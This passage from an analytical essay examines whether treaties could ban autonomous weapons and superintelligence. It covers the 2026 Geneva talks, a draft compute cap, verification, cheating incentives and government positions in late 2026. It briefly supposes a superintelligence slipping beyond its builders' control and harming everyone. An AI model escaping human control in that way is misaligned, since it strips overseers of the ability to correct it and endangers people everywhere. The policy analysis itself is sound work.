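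Governments discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 parties to the convention that contains the laser protocol. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference decides by consensus, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way over the last night. At about two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed, and governments had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, with no promise that it would be binding.

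A group of experts will report in 2028. According to Stanciuc, the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

Supporters could leave the conference and write their own treaty, as Canada and its partners did with landmines, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. Judging by the five questions, supporters would do better with a narrow ban. For example, the ICRC has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, which would still let navies shoot down missiles automatically. That rule is simpler than a ban on all autonomy. But armies in Ukraine use drones to hunt individual soldiers every day, so they would give up much more than they did with blinding lasers.

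Fear of retaliation would only weakly enforce even a narrow ban, because the victim could retaliate in kind but often could not prove that a machine had chosen the target. Stigma would therefore have to provide most of the enforcement, and it might have time to work. If one army broke the ban, the others would survive and could condemn the violation, tighten the rule and try again.

### A cap on training

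If superintelligence did what its builders told it to, banning it would require governments to give up something more useful than any older ban has. It might win wars and also cure diseases. If nobody could control it, it would do the country that built it more harm than good. Two officials in the same ministry could therefore disagree about whether a treaty banning it demanded a large sacrifice or none, depending on whether they thought it could be controlled.

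"No AI" would be as simple a rule as "no gas", but hospitals, banks and armies already use AI, and hardly anyone proposes to abolish it. "No superintelligence" would be almost as simple to state but hard to verify. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and inspectors cannot reasonably test for that, so the working rule has to be a numerical limit.

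A fixed limit on training operations becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, a hundred times the draft's limit, and that better methods halve this figure every year. After seven years someone could train the system without breaking the limit. The draft therefore lets the agency's director change the limit immediately for thirty days, after which a majority of a fifteen-member council has to approve the change. It also restricts research into more efficient training. The need for revision makes the limit more like the old ones on battleships and warheads than like "no gas", and negotiators would have to keep reopening it.

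Violations should be easier to see than with autonomous weapons, at least for now. Miotti notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The data centres that house the chips use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Those images cannot show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden system, so the agency would need access to the chips themselves. Miotti also warns that chips and methods could improve enough within a few years to make monitoring impossible.

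Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not yet part of a country's ordinary economy. Katzke and Futerman think general AI meets neither condition, but a project to build superintelligence would meet both. That may be true of a secret government project, but it is less true if companies build superintelligence by improving products they already sell, in the data centres that already serve their customers. Inspectors would then see commercial and perhaps military secrets, and governments often prefer an arms race to revealing them.

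The last two questions are the hardest to answer for a cap. In the earlier model of two rivals, a cheater gains for a year or so and is then worse off in every later year. If the cheater finishes a superintelligence that it can control, nobody may be able to punish it. If it can't control the system, everyone is harmed, including the rival it cheated. Either way, rivals have to respond before the cheater finishes the system.

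This is why the draft treaty and *Superintelligence Strategy* both allow for sabotage and air strikes. But a government that acts early has to rely on incomplete evidence, which can be wrong. In 2003 the United States told the world that Iraq had biological weapons factories, which did not exist. The draft says parties should not treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, but China or the United States is unlikely to comply if the strike destroys its largest data centre. A treaty meant to provide strategic stability could therefore give rivals a new reason to strike first.

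Stigma seems of little use after a violation if the consequences come too fast for anyone to feel ashamed. It might help more beforehand, because very few people know how to train the most capable systems. A note in the draft cites David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large training budget. If even a few dozen of them refused such work on moral grounds, it would matter much more than a few dozen soldiers refusing to lay mines.

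People who think the work is monstrous are also more likely to report it. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and a well-informed whistleblower could warn inspectors about work that satellites can't detect. The warning might still come late, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which no insider described until fourteen years after the ban took effect.

### Whether a taboo could form in time

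Tegmark reports that guesses about when superintelligence will arrive range from two years to ten. Campaigners have won treaties in that time. The landmine ban, for example, opened for signature five years after its supporters founded their coalition. However, a reliable taboo can take much longer to develop than a treaty, and the Baltic states left the landmine ban even after about twenty years of membership.

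The stigma against nuclear weapons probably formed faster than any other. American leaders were complaining about it by 1953, eight years after Hiroshima. But by then people knew what an atomic bomb does to a city. No comparable disaster has shown them what superintelligence could do, and an accident bad enough to persuade everyone might leave no chance to act. A smaller disaster could shock people in time, although they might blame the company responsible rather than the goal of building ever more capable systems.

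Campaigners have the advantage that superintelligence does not exist yet, just as gas shells did not in 1899. But AI companies already employ thousands of people and have promised investors a great deal.

### A ban that is supposed to end

The 2025 statement also has a problem that opponents of poison gas never faced, because the ban it seeks is conditional. Tegmark's institute says that superintelligence should stay forbidden until researchers know how to control it and the public agrees, whereas the signatories of the Geneva Protocol did not expect to accept poison gas if scientists made it safe. A taboo is poorly suited to a conditional ban, because lifting the ban would require people to start weighing risks and benefits again.

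Suppose the campaign succeeds and by 2045 most people regard building a superintelligence much as they regard cloning a child. Researchers then announce that they have solved the control problem. Politicians who proposed a vote on lifting the ban would sound depraved, and few scientists would risk their reputations by joining the "broad scientific consensus" that the statement requires. The world might go without new medicines for decades because of a fear that was no longer well founded. Some supporters would accept that loss, since a ban that lasts too long is much better than one that ends too early.

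Campaigners could avoid this by repeating that the ban is temporary, as Russell does, but that would weaken the stigma. Companies could agree with the ban and claim every year that they had met its conditions. Such application disputes endanger a norm if they never end. The statement also gives no way to decide whether a consensus exists.

The draft treaty's voting rules create the same difficulty. Its council could raise the cap by majority vote, but changing the basic prohibition on superintelligence would require every party to agree. A single government could therefore keep the ban in force indefinitely, either out of conviction or because it was behind and the ban worked to its advantage.

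Better methods of control would bring a ban based on mutual security closer to the point where it was no longer necessary, but they would also make cheating more attractive, because a cheater could expect to survive if it succeeded. In the trust dilemma, safety research therefore raises W. A cap on training might be most fragile just before it became unnecessary, unless the rivals shared the research and agreed in advance on how to lift the cap together.

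### Where governments stand in late 2026

The British government has made the most prominent appeal so far. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he asked nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" there. It would commit governments to four broad aims:

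- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's reasoning is closest to Browne's, since he appeals to a danger that all countries share. He did not call AI shameful, and said it could transform healthcare and create good jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute supported him with a technical warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). His line in the sand is not yet a clear line in Schelling's sense, because he did not propose a cap on training or name a kind of system that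 nobody may build. His demand for human control is also in tension with his government's reported resistance, nine days earlier, to binding rules on autonomous weapons.

After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The leaders did not agree on limits. Xi Jinping wanted AI to remain "under human control", while Donald Trump said of regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

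Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November, when they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

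The incident channel and the promise about military decisions both belong to the mutual-security tradition. A hotline helps each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and each would be safer if the other's software could not start a war. Neither country gives up much under these measures, and none of the announced understandings limits how capable a system either may build. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, a step closer to what Dodge and Hochberg recommend than to anything in the draft treaty.
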